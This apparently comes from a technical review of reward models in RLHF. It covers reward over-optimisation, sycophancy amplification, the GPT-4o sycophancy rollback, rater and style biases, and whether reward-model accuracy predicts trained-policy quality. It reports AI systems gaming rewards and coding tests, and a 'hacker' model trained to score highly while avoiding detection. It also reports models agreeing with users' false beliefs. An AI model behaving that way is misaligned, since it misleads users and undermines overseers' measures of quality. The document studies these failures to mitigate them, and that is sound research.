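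Ensembles require extra computation, since every output needs several scores. A developer can at least choose a reward model with little computation. The covariance formula of Monteiro Paes and colleagues predicts the gain in gold score from the reference policy's outputs alone, so a developer with a trusted measure of quality can compare candidate reward models before training anything. In their experiments, fewer than a thousand samples per prompt were usually enough to predict the gain in the training score. However, the estimate converges more slowly when β is small, and a thousand samples will probably miss an output that the reference policy writes one time in a million.

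### Reweighting the pairs

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) attributes over-optimisation in DPO to a penalty that stops working as the policy changes. Near the start of training, part of the DPO loss acts like a KL penalty, because it discourages large gaps in log-ratio between the two outputs in a pair. Once the policy's outputs no longer resemble those in the pairs, the penalty applies to outputs the policy rarely writes and doesn't restrain the new ones.

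Their remedy borrows importance sampling, a standard way to estimate an average over one distribution using samples from another. It multiplies each pair's loss by

[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] · [π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)],

with a cap so that a few pairs can't dominate. Pairs that the current policy would still write keep their influence, and the others fade. In the ibuprofen example, the displaced policy had halved the probability of the careful answer and cut that of the dismissive one to about 7 percent of its original value. The weight on that pair would then be about 0.03, so training on it would almost have stopped.

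The researchers tested this on Llama-3.2-3B, using a gold reward model to label and judge summaries. With a very weak penalty, β = 0.01, the quality of ordinary DPO and most of its variants peaked after 30 to 40 percent of the data and then declined. The reweighted version's KL divergence levelled off at about 30, and it kept its quality. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, GPT-4 preferred the reweighted version's answers to the dataset's chosen answers in 74.0 percent of comparisons, compared with 71.1 percent for DPO.

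The main alternative was χ-PO, which adds a chi-squared penalty to DPO's KL penalty, applying the idea that Laidlaw and colleagues recommend. It also avoided the decline at β = 0.01. On AlpacaEval 2.0 it scored 6.9 percent, slightly ahead of the reweighted version at 6.3 and DPO at 5.8, but on the Anthropic data its win rate was only 67.2 percent. These differences are small and come from a single small model. Reweighting also can't correct a bad output that has already become common, because it uses no fresh samples.

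### Auditing the reward

The last row of the table above comes from a method that searches for a score's weaknesses before the main training begins. Beigi and colleagues train two models, a hacker and an auditor, against a fixed reward model. The hacker is a language model trained with reinforcement learning to get high scores and avoid detection. The auditor is a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability that an output is genuinely good.

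The auditor learns from good and bad examples. The good ones are outputs that people preferred and that also pass a task-specific check. The bad ones are exploits found by the hacker. Because a high score may be deserved, the researchers identify exploits using the reward model's internal summary of each text. In each preference pair, the step from the rejected answer's summary to the preferred answer's gives a direction of improvement. An output counts as an exploit if it scores well above the preferred answer but lies in a different direction. The auditor trains on new tricks as the hacker finds them, and a store of earlier tricks keeps it from forgetting those.

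In the main training, the reward becomes

score · (auditor's probability)^γ,

where γ sets how severe the correction is. With γ = 1, an output that scores 3 earns a reward of 2.7 if the auditor's probability is 0.9, and only 0.3 if it is 0.1.

This reduced the rate at which Llama gave in to users from 67.6 to 36.4 percent, close to the starting model's 34.1, with almost no loss of helpfulness. Gaming of the coding tests fell from 56.9 to 18.4 percent. To separate the auditor's contribution from the hacker's, Beigi and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the hacker's outputs and used it without an auditor. Gaming then fell only to 32.3 percent, so the auditor accounts for a good part of the improvement. The results for Llama-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B followed the same pattern.

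Even with the method, gaming was almost five times as common as in the starting model. The researchers tested it on three kinds of exploitation that they already knew how to measure, and the auditor's good examples relied on those measurements. Such measurements are often unavailable for open-ended writing, where developers most need a learned score. The rule for picking out exploits could also penalise an answer that is better than the preferred one in an unusual way.

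The reward formula has a weakness too, because it depends on where the score's zero lies. If an output scores −2 and the auditor's probability is 0.1, the corrected reward is −0.2, so detecting a suspected exploit raises its reward. The zero point is arbitrary, so a developer would have to shift the scores until they are all positive, and the size of the shift would affect how strongly the auditor influences training.

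## What does a learned score reward by mistake?

Many of the errors that a policy exploits are systematic. They come from raters' biases, from superficial features that good answers tend to share, and from the biases of the language model underneath the scoring function. Contrastive training on the score inherits these errors too, and even DPO on human judgements learns the raters' biases.

### Agreement with the user

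Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. In the previous section's comparison of remedies, PPO doubled the rate at which Llama gave in when users disputed a correct answer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on a score increases sycophancy.

They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief. In one of their examples, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes". Let A be 1 if an output agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects the user. If training finds the exact solution to the reinforcement learning objective, the probability of agreeing changes by

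Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z(x),

where the covariance is taken over the reference policy's outputs. This is the covariance formula from the previous section, with agreement in place of the gold score. Agreement becomes more common if agreeing outputs have a higher average value of exp(r/β) than correcting ones.

Suppose the reference policy agrees with the claim about muscle 30 percent of the time, and agreeing answers score 1.5 while correcting ones score 1. Training with β = 1 raises the rate of agreement to 41 percent, and β = 0.25 raises it to 76 percent. If the reference policy agrees only 1 percent of the time, the same two settings raise the rate to 1.6 and 7 percent. The rate rises by far fewer percentage points when the reference policy already corrects the claim almost every time. The formula also applies to DPO, which has the same exact solution.

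With weak optimisation, only the average scores of the two kinds of answer matter, but with strong optimisation a few extreme scores can reverse the result. Suppose agreeing answers always score 1, while correcting answers score 0 nine times in ten and 5 otherwise. Agreeing answers have the higher average, 1 to 0.5, so under weak optimisation (β = 5) the rate of agreement rises slightly, from 50 to 51 percent. Under stronger optimisation (β = 1) it falls to 15 percent, because the few corrections that score 5 become much more likely. In the same way, a few very highly rated flattering answers could increase agreement even if the score favours correction on average.

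Shapira and colleagues then relate the score to raters' preferences. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the average score gap between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one. The kind of answer that wins more often can therefore have the lower average score. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer to a correction 60 percent of the time in nine out of ten cases, but only 1 percent of the time in the tenth, where agreeing is dangerous. Agreeing answers win 54 percent of comparisons, yet their average score is about 0.1 lower than that of the corrections.

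Raters may reward answers that agree with the user, whichever side the user takes, so the score learns to favour agreement in general. A developer can't remove this bias by including users from both sides of a debate. In 2024, Sharma and colleagues analysed human preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

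One possible reason is that raters find agreement more supportive. Another is that a rater who shares the user's mistake will mark the correction as wrong. If the second reason matters, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but don't test it.

### How often does the score favour agreement?

To measure the bias, the researchers used a public set of factual questions to which a user adds a wrong suggestion or a challenge such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. They scored the answers with three open reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

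The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no better. However, the two instructions may also have produced different styles, and the researchers didn't control for length or warmth. Some prompts also contain no mistake. For example, one asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and agreeing with that is harmless.

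They then tested whether the score gap predicts the effect of optimisation. They sampled n answers from a second model and selected the highest-scoring one. As n grew, the selected answer agreed with the user more often on prompts where the score had favoured agreement, and less often on the other prompts. This is good evidence for the mechanism because the gap had been measured on another model's answers. A version of the second model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the version before PPO, though this comparison alone doesn't show that the score gap was responsible.

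### The smallest correction

The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty λ from the score of every output that agrees with a false belief. For a single prompt, the penalty is

λ = max{0, β ln(m₁/m₀)},

where m₁ and m₀ are the average values of exp(r/β) among the reference policy's agreeing and correcting outputs. In the muscle example, λ is 0.5, which cancels the gap in score. The trained policy then agrees 30 percent of the time, as it did before training.

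Shapira and colleagues prove that this is the smallest correction that works. Among all policies that agree no more often than the reference policy, it gives the one with the lowest KL divergence from the policy that ordinary training would have produced. With only two kinds of answer, the argument is short:

- A policy consists of a rate of agreement and a mix of wordings within each kind of answer. Its divergence from the ordinary policy is the sum of a part due to the rate and a part due to the mixes.
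- Leaving both mixes as ordinary training made them reduces the second part to zero.
- The first part grows as the rate moves away from the 41 percent that ordinary training produces. The best permitted rate is therefore the highest one, 30 percent.
- Reaching that rate without changing the mixes means multiplying the probability of every agreeing answer by one factor and that of every correcting answer by another. Subtracting a constant from the agreeing answers' scores does exactly this.

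Training can therefore still make the corrections clearer and kinder. It doesn't remove the sycophancy that the reference policy already had.

The guarantee assumes that the developer can tell during training which prompts contain false beliefs and which outputs endorse them. A detector would make mistakes, and the policy could learn to exploit them, for instance by hinting at agreement. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would also take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty that keeps agreement from rising on average. They haven't tested the correction. Papadatos and Freedman showed in 2024 that subtracting a measure of agreement from the score reduces sycophancy in best-of-n selection. It is still unknown whether the smallest penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

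### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released model is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update and just afterwards published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account on 2 May.

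OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, the company had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

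OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably added to the problem, but OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separates its effect from those of the other changes. The company also found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases.

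The checks before release failed for a related reason. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. These trials measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so they were likely to favour agreeable answers, as the new training signal did. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the user trials had gone well, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

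### Raters under strain

Raters' judgements might also change with their working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that distressed or exhausted raters come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation and postpone practical advice. If so, a score learned from their judgements would reflect the raters' state as well as the quality of the answers.

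Suppose 20 percent of labels come from raters under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer. A pair that would have split 50–50 then splits 53–47, which creates a score gap of 0.12. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the validating answer by 3.3. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't help, because the average shift stays at three points. Shared conditions also make errors harder to detect. If raters work in groups of 200 and judgements within a group correlate at 0.1, 1,000 raters provide only as much information as 48 independent ones.

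These numbers are illustrative. Researchers and journalists have documented psychological strain among content moderators, some of whom work for the kinds of contractor that also supply preference raters. Nobody has measured whether strain changes preference labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot study that would look for the predicted style in three versions of an open model, but it would test only whether their measures work. Establishing the cause would require controlled experiments or records of individual raters, and companies rarely release those records.

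### Tone, eloquence and length

A score can also reward a feature that often accompanies good answers. Suppose raters choose the longer of two answers 60 percent of the time because it usually contains more useful detail. A scoring function trained on their choices can lower its loss by rewarding length, which is easier to recognise than useful detail. The policy can then raise its score by adding words without adding detail. AlpacaEval has a length-corrected version because of this problem.

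Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, looked for such features in a widely used public dataset, Anthropic's 160,800 pairs of conversations judged for helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared a small open reward model trained on these pairs with a version trained without them. GPT-4 Turbo marked each conversation for 19 features, including eloquence and positive tone. The researchers then estimated how much each feature adds to the score when the others stay the same.

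Training on the pairs had much of the intended effect. A harmless conversation scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one before this training and 2.09 points higher after it. Eloquence still added 0.81 points, down from 1.40. Scores ranged from −8.5 to 6.2, so this bonus is modest, but a language model can easily get it by becoming more eloquent.

Even after training, the reward model gave the higher score to the conversation that people had rejected in 26 percent of pairs. Revel and colleagues call this alignment resistance. They also checked whether GPT-4 Turbo sided with the human choice, apparently leaving out pairs where it saw no difference:

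| Did the reward model match the human choice? | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after training | 48% | 86% |
| Only after training | 26% | 74% |
| Neither before nor after | 18% | 34% |
| Only before training | 8% | 47% |

Where the reward model resisted throughout, GPT-4 Turbo usually disagreed with the human choice too. GPT-4 Turbo also found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73 percent of all pairs. Much of the resistance may come from unclear or mistaken labels, but the reward model and GPT-4 Turbo could also share a bias that the human raters lacked. A reward model that matches 74 percent of human choices is not obviously failing, since the InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about as often.

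A rewriting test gives more direct evidence about style. Another language model rewrote 1 percent of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning, and the reward model's agreement with people fell from 74 to 71 percent. Of the features tracked, only tone had a statistically significant effect. Making a chosen text less positive raised the odds of a new error by 13 percent, and making a rejected text more positive raised them by 12 percent. These effects are small, and they come from a 2024 test of a reward model with 435 million parameters.

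### Values inherited from the base model

A reward model can keep the leanings of the language model it is built on, even after training on preferences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading open reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma.

They give the reward model a question that calls for a one-word answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", then score every token in its vocabulary as the answer and rank the tokens by score. This way, they don't have to choose which answers to test. In earlier work, variations of "Freedom" ranked highest for this question in a Llama-based model and variations of "Love" ranked highest in a Gemma-based one, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

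To test this more widely, the researchers used 54 versions of the question, half of which asked about the worst thing instead of the greatest. They also used a list of 263 words that psychologists had sorted into agency words, which concern individual goals (such as "success" and "skills"), and communion words, which concern ties to other people (such as "friends" and "relationships"). For the greatest thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of 5 communion words and no agency words for the Gemma group, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama group.

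The difference was already present in the language models. Christian and colleagues found the same pattern when they ranked the words by the probability that Llama and Gemma gave them, even in versions not yet trained to follow instructions. They also calculated an implicit reward, as in DPO, with Gemma as the reference policy and Llama as the trained one. Very rare tokens can have huge log-ratios, so the researchers multiplied each log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. "Freedom" came out highest and "Love" second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, and the gap generally grew with model size.

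The researchers trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings, to find out how much preference data would remove the bias. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection, more data reduced the gap, and about 100,000 pairs seemed necessary to counter it. But 100,000 pairs did not close the gap between either model and a reward model built on Qwen, which favoured communion even more than Gemma did.

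A large gap also remained in two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method deliberately preserves the language model's ability to write, which may also preserve its values.

One-word answers are an unusual test, and these experiments measured scores rather than the behaviour of policies trained on those scores. Preference data may also contain few comparisons that bear on whether freedom is better than love, in which case little in the data would correct the base model's leaning. The results still give developers a reason to compare reward models built on different base models.

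### Certainty where people disagree

When a question has several good answers, a score can be far too confident about which one people prefer. In an illustration from *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), a reward model gives "Fall" an 85 percent chance of being preferred to "Summer" as the best season. Most training pairs have only one label each, so the data rarely show directly whether people disagree.

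Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer in 150 pairs from six public datasets. The correlation between their estimates and the predictions of a small open reward model was 0.80 on prompts with one correct answer and 0.57 on prompts with several. Among the prompts with several correct answers, the correlation was only 0.25 on those from datasets the reward model had not trained on.

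In reinforcement learning, this false certainty moves the policy too far towards one answer. Plain DPO on pairs labelled by the score treats every preference as certain, regardless of the score's confidence.

The proposed repair adds a margin to the loss for each pair. Llama-3 70B judges the pair ten times, with some randomness, and the margin m measures how lopsided the votes are:

m = |votes for the first answer − 5| / 5.

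A unanimous vote gives a margin of 1, an 8–2 vote gives 0.6 and an even split gives 0. The loss becomes

−ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m),

so training pushes harder for a wide gap when the votes agree. For an evenly split pair, this is just the ordinary loss. The margin therefore makes contested pairs less certain only indirectly, by changing what the function learns from the other pairs.

The correlation rose modestly, from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several correct answers and from 0.25 to 0.38 on those from unfamiliar datasets. It stayed at 0.80 on prompts with one correct answer. Results became slightly worse on two of the six datasets, though with 25 pairs from each, such changes may be due to chance. The method also assumes that repeated answers from one language model vary in the same way as the opinions of different people. Padmakumar and colleagues would prefer several human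 judgements per pair and offer the synthetic votes as a cheaper substitute.

### A score built from readable parts

A scoring function with a scalar head outputs a score without an explanation, so developers usually find its biases by testing for them one at a time. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built a score whose parts a developer can read and change. They had Claude Opus 4.7 derive 329 criteria from the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models. Each criterion describes one behaviour, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. The score is a weighted sum of an output's marks on these criteria.

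The judge can't identify sycophancy from the output alone, because the model might have given the same answer without seeing the user's opinion. The judge therefore compares the output with new answers to the same prompt with that opinion removed. If the substance differs, the output counts as sycophantic.

The researchers worked with three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model ranked a set of candidate answers using the constitution and scored them on the criteria. To reduce computation, the researchers used only 89 criteria, mostly ones on which the candidates clearly differed. They fitted the criteria's weights to predict the rankings, then trained each model to imitate the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt.

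Gemma's fitted score gave sycophancy a positive weight, even though the constitution discourages it. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. With an ordinary reward model, a developer might not have noticed Gemma's bias until after training. Here the researchers could see that the weight had the wrong sign and could change it.

To test the effect of changing the penalty on sycophancy, researchers asked the trained models to rate the same text after the user claimed to like it or to dislike it. A stronger penalty greatly reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models. It also reduced the difference for arguments, although the training examples contained only poems and mathematical solutions. Some difference remained, partly because the judge sometimes missed sycophantic answers.

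A second experiment tested whether biased labels affect the policy when nobody edits the weights. The models recommended either a job held mostly by women or one held mostly by men to people whose names and pronouns indicated their gender. The researchers altered a growing share of the preference labels to favour the stereotypical job. As that share grew, policies trained with ordinary neural reward models recommended the stereotypical job more often, and the bias spread to film recommendations, while policies trained with the readable score hardly changed.

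The criteria provide this protection by leaving information out. One criterion records whether the model treats men and women differently, but none records whether a recommendation favours men or women, so the score can't directly learn to prefer stereotypical recommendations. The bias could still enter through another criterion that correlates with them. Leaving information out can also prevent the score from learning something useful, so the developer has to decide in advance which distinctions matter.

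Other edits also mostly worked as intended. Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering it on liberal ones by the same amount made the models' answers more conservative, including on political topics absent from training. Raising the weight on helpfulness made the models more helpful but also more willing to assist with harmful requests, because the researchers had chosen prompts on which helpfulness conflicts with avoiding harm. It also made some models' answers more liberal, so the weights aren't completely independent. Scores on general tests of knowledge and instruction following stayed broadly stable across the settings, though some models did worse than before training.

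These experiments optimized the score only weakly, because the models just imitated the best of a fixed set of answers. A policy trained with reinforcement learning could learn to produce outputs that the judge marks too generously, or adopt bad behaviour that no criterion covers. The judge is also a language model, so its marks may have hidden biases even when the score's weights are readable.

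## Does a more accurate score train a better model?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the better output the higher score. Accuracy is a good predictor of how well a reward model picks the best of several finished outputs, but a much poorer predictor of a policy's quality after reinforcement learning, because that quality also depends on how far apart the scores are and on which outputs the policy writes.

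### How developers test reward models

Most early tests used pairs of outputs. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, put one right answer among three wrong ones in most of their test, which lowers the result of guessing from 50 to 25 percent. They collected 1,865 prompts, about 70 percent of them unpublished requests from real users. The last column gives the results of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model they tested:

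| Area | Prompts | What the reward model has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Spot factual errors, often deep in an answer | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Check a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Find the correct solution | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Judge when a model should refuse | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Reject answers that drift from the question | 98.4 |
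| Ties | 102 | Put every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly favouring one right answer | 81.2 |

The overall score is the plain average, 84.1. In June 2026, *Skill-RM* still listed the Skywork model ahead of the other scalar reward models in its comparison. Judges that use rubrics have different strengths. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a judge with learned rubrics scored higher than the Skywork model on precise instructions (81.9 to 64.1) but lower on safety (72.4 to 96.7).

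Another test, RM-Bench, varies the style and length of the answers. In its hard pairs, the worse answer has the more impressive style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists an older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model at 42.1 percent on these pairs, worse than guessing. A newer 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, trained on 40 million preference pairs, scores 93.5 percent on the hard pairs and 96.0 percent on the whole test.

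### What accuracy predicts

Malik and colleagues first used best-of-n selection to check whether their test, RewardBench 2, predicts useful results. The model Tulu 3 8B SFT generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. A reward model's RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers it selected.

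They then used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO. These are five of the results, with averages over seven tests for best-of-16 and nine for PPO:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from the policy's starting model, high score | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Same, medium score | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Same, lower score | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
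| Same, trained on deliberately flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The policy averaged 54.1 before PPO, so training with the most accurate reward model in this experiment barely improved it, even though that reward model gave the best selections.

In the published figures for all 17 reward models, the RewardBench 2 score has a correlation of 0.72 with the result of PPO. That positive correlation comes from three models trained on flipped labels. Without them, it is −0.72, while the correlation with best-of-16 is still 0.66. RewardBench 2 can therefore identify a very bad reward model, but it couldn't rank the decent ones for PPO.

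Malik and colleagues attribute the poor PPO results to a mismatch between the reward model and the policy. Reward models did worse if they came from a different line of models than the policy or had been trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO. Excluding reward models trained on flipped labels, the nine with neither mismatch all brought the policy to a score between 59.5 and 60.7. The researchers recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own model instead of downloading the reward model.

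Earlier work had found similar problems. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), moderately accurate reward models produced better language models than the most accurate ones did. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training.

Newer tests have tried to better predict the trained model's performance. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether a reward model follows individual users' preferences. Its rank correlation with results was 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO, which is weak but better than the 0.03 to 0.14 of two other personalised tests. *R-Align* (2026) studies judges that write out their reasons. On one dataset, the judges' accuracy had a correlation of 0.37 with the trained policies' performance, while a measure that also checks the judges'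 reasons had a correlation of 0.95. However, all the judges had accuracies between 73 and 76 percent, a range too narrow for accuracy to predict much.

### Why an accurate score can train slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the puzzle by reward variance, which is how much the score varies across the policy's own outputs to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference in score between two outputs sampled from the policy. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure this spread.

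Suppose two scoring functions rank the answers about ibuprofen in the same, correct order, with the same reference policy as before (20 percent dismissive, 50 percent vague and 30 percent careful):

| | Narrow score | Wide score |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissive, vague, careful | 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 | 0, 1, 2 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Reward variance | 0.000049 | 0.49 |
| First push towards the careful answer | 0.0027 | 0.27 |
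| Careful answer at the exact solution, β = 1 | 30.3% | 59% |

The push on an output is its probability multiplied by its advantage, which is its score minus the policy's average score. In a simple policy with a separate logit for each output, the push is how fast training raises that logit, the number the policy converts into a probability. The narrow score makes this push 100 times smaller, so without a KL penalty, training takes 100 times as long to reach the same policy.

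Razin and colleagues prove a general limit for language models. The time that training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least

constant / (average reward variance)^(1/3).

The average is over all the training prompts, and the limit applies to both the true reward and the learned one. The constant depends on the desired gain, the KL penalty, the maximum output length and how sensitive the network is to its weights. The narrow score's variance is 10,000 times smaller, so the minimum time is about 22 times longer. Conversely, *MMR1* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the expected gain in reward from one small update is at least proportional to the variance.

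Multiplying the narrow scores by 100 would remove the difference in this example. A real scoring function is harder to fix if its scores vary widely overall but are similar for the outputs that the policy writes. For instance, it might use most of its range to separate fluent answers from gibberish, which does not help a policy that never writes gibberish. Multiplying all the scores also magnifies the noise in updates estimated from a few samples. When Razin and colleagues tried multiplying the scores in preliminary experiments, the pattern of results did not change.

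They also prove that a perfectly accurate score can take arbitrarily long to improve a policy that an almost entirely inaccurate score improves quickly. The inaccurate score puts one good output far above the rest and ranks nearly all the others backwards. With 100 possible outputs, it ranks at most 2 percent of pairs correctly, but the policy soon learns to write the good output. The proof assumes exact gradients, very small updates and a separate logit for each output.

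The best score also depends on the policy, and two policies of equal quality can need different reward models. If a score separates one excellent output from everything else, a policy that already writes that output now and then will improve quickly, but one that almost never writes it will improve slowly because its scores are nearly constant.

### Testing the explanation

To test this, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, with a larger reward model providing the gold score. They fitted five reward models to different mixtures of pairs from the policy and pairs from a public dataset. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps in the gold score while keeping its order. All the scores were on a common scale. Four of the reward models had these properties, shown with those of the gold score:

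| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on the dataset's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Half from the policy | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| None from the policy | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Perfect order, shrunken gaps | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold score | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the prompts, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in gold score. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's outputs and −0.51 for accuracy on the dataset's outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, one of them built to be accurate but slow, so the negative correlations don't mean that accuracy usually does harm.

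In the first couple of passes, training on one of the learned scores raised the gold score faster than training on the gold score itself. This advantage disappeared with longer training, when the gains from learned scores levelled off sooner and could reverse. Models trained on more accurate scores reached a given quality while moving less from the starting policy.

A second experiment, with publicly available reward models, shows that choosing a reward model by variance alone can fail. One reward model had the highest variance for every policy. Training on it produced the largest gain in its own score but not in the gold score, because it was inaccurate. The best reward model depended on the policy.

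Fitting teaches a scoring function to order the pairs in its dataset, but reinforcement learning applies the function to whatever the policy writes. In the table, a reward model trained only on the dataset's pairs ordered 76 percent of those pairs correctly, but only 59 percent of pairs from the policy. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this gap in accuracy trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

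### Which errors do harm?

Accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, but some errors hardly affect training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove that wrong scores for outputs the policy rarely writes have little effect over a limited period of training. Longer training can still make such outputs common through over-optimisation. Unless the output is one of the best, a wrong score below the policy's average is also usually harmless, because training still makes that output less likely.

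An error in the score can even help training. Suppose a policy writes a vague answer 50 percent of the time, a dismissive one 49 percent and a careful one 1 percent, and their true values are 0.8, −1 and 1 respectively. The average value is −0.08. Training first pushes each answer up or down by its probability times the difference between its value and the average, which is 0.44 for the vague answer and only 0.011 for the careful one. The policy can end up writing the vague answer almost every time, and then it learns very slowly because its outputs hardly vary. A score that wrongly gave the vague answer −1 would push only the careful answer up from the start.

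The same thing can happen with partial credit, which many rubrics give. Shang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier at first, giving half a point for each sometimes taught the model only the easier one, while a reward given only for following both could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy, either kind of reward usually worked.

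The researchers also adjusted accuracy to ignore an error if every rejected output scores below the policy's average. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each and compared the gains in gold score. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

### When the spacing doesn't matter

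Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate score is always optimal for best-of-n selection, because the method uses only the order of the scores. This fits the high correlation that Malik and colleagues found.

Plain DPO on pairs labelled by rank also ignores the spacing between scores, so training would be identical with the narrow and wide scores. Spacing still matters for methods that fit the size of the gap, such as REBEL, and noise is more likely to flip a pair's label when the score is narrow. Razin and colleagues leave open which properties of a score matter most for contrastive training, and no theorem has established this yet.

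GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation also removes the difference in scale, but it can amplify noise. Suppose each score contains random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. That is about an eighth of the spread of the wide scores and twelve times the spread of the narrow ones. After the division, both sets of advantages have the same overall size, but those from the narrow scores are almost entirely noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in such updates is inversely proportional to the reward variance.

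Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, tested GRPO without the division on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a learned score. Removing the division raised the win rate from 48.7 to 52.6 percent on AlpacaEval and from 61.1 to 68.1 percent on creative writing in Arena-Hard. On mathematics, where a program gave exact pass/fail rewards, the division made little difference.

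Even with exact rewards, the division changes which prompts count most. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for a prompt with success rate p, GRPO with large groups weights a small improvement by 1/√(p(1 − p)). The same improvement therefore counts about five times as much at a success rate of 1 percent as at 50 percent.

### What to measure before training

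A developer should start by sampling several outputs from the policy for each of a set of training prompts, then have people or a trusted judge compare some of them. These comparisons measure the score's accuracy on the outputs it will rank. For best-of-n, the most useful check is whether the highest-scoring output is actually good. For DPO on the best and worst outputs, the developer should check both ends of the ranking.

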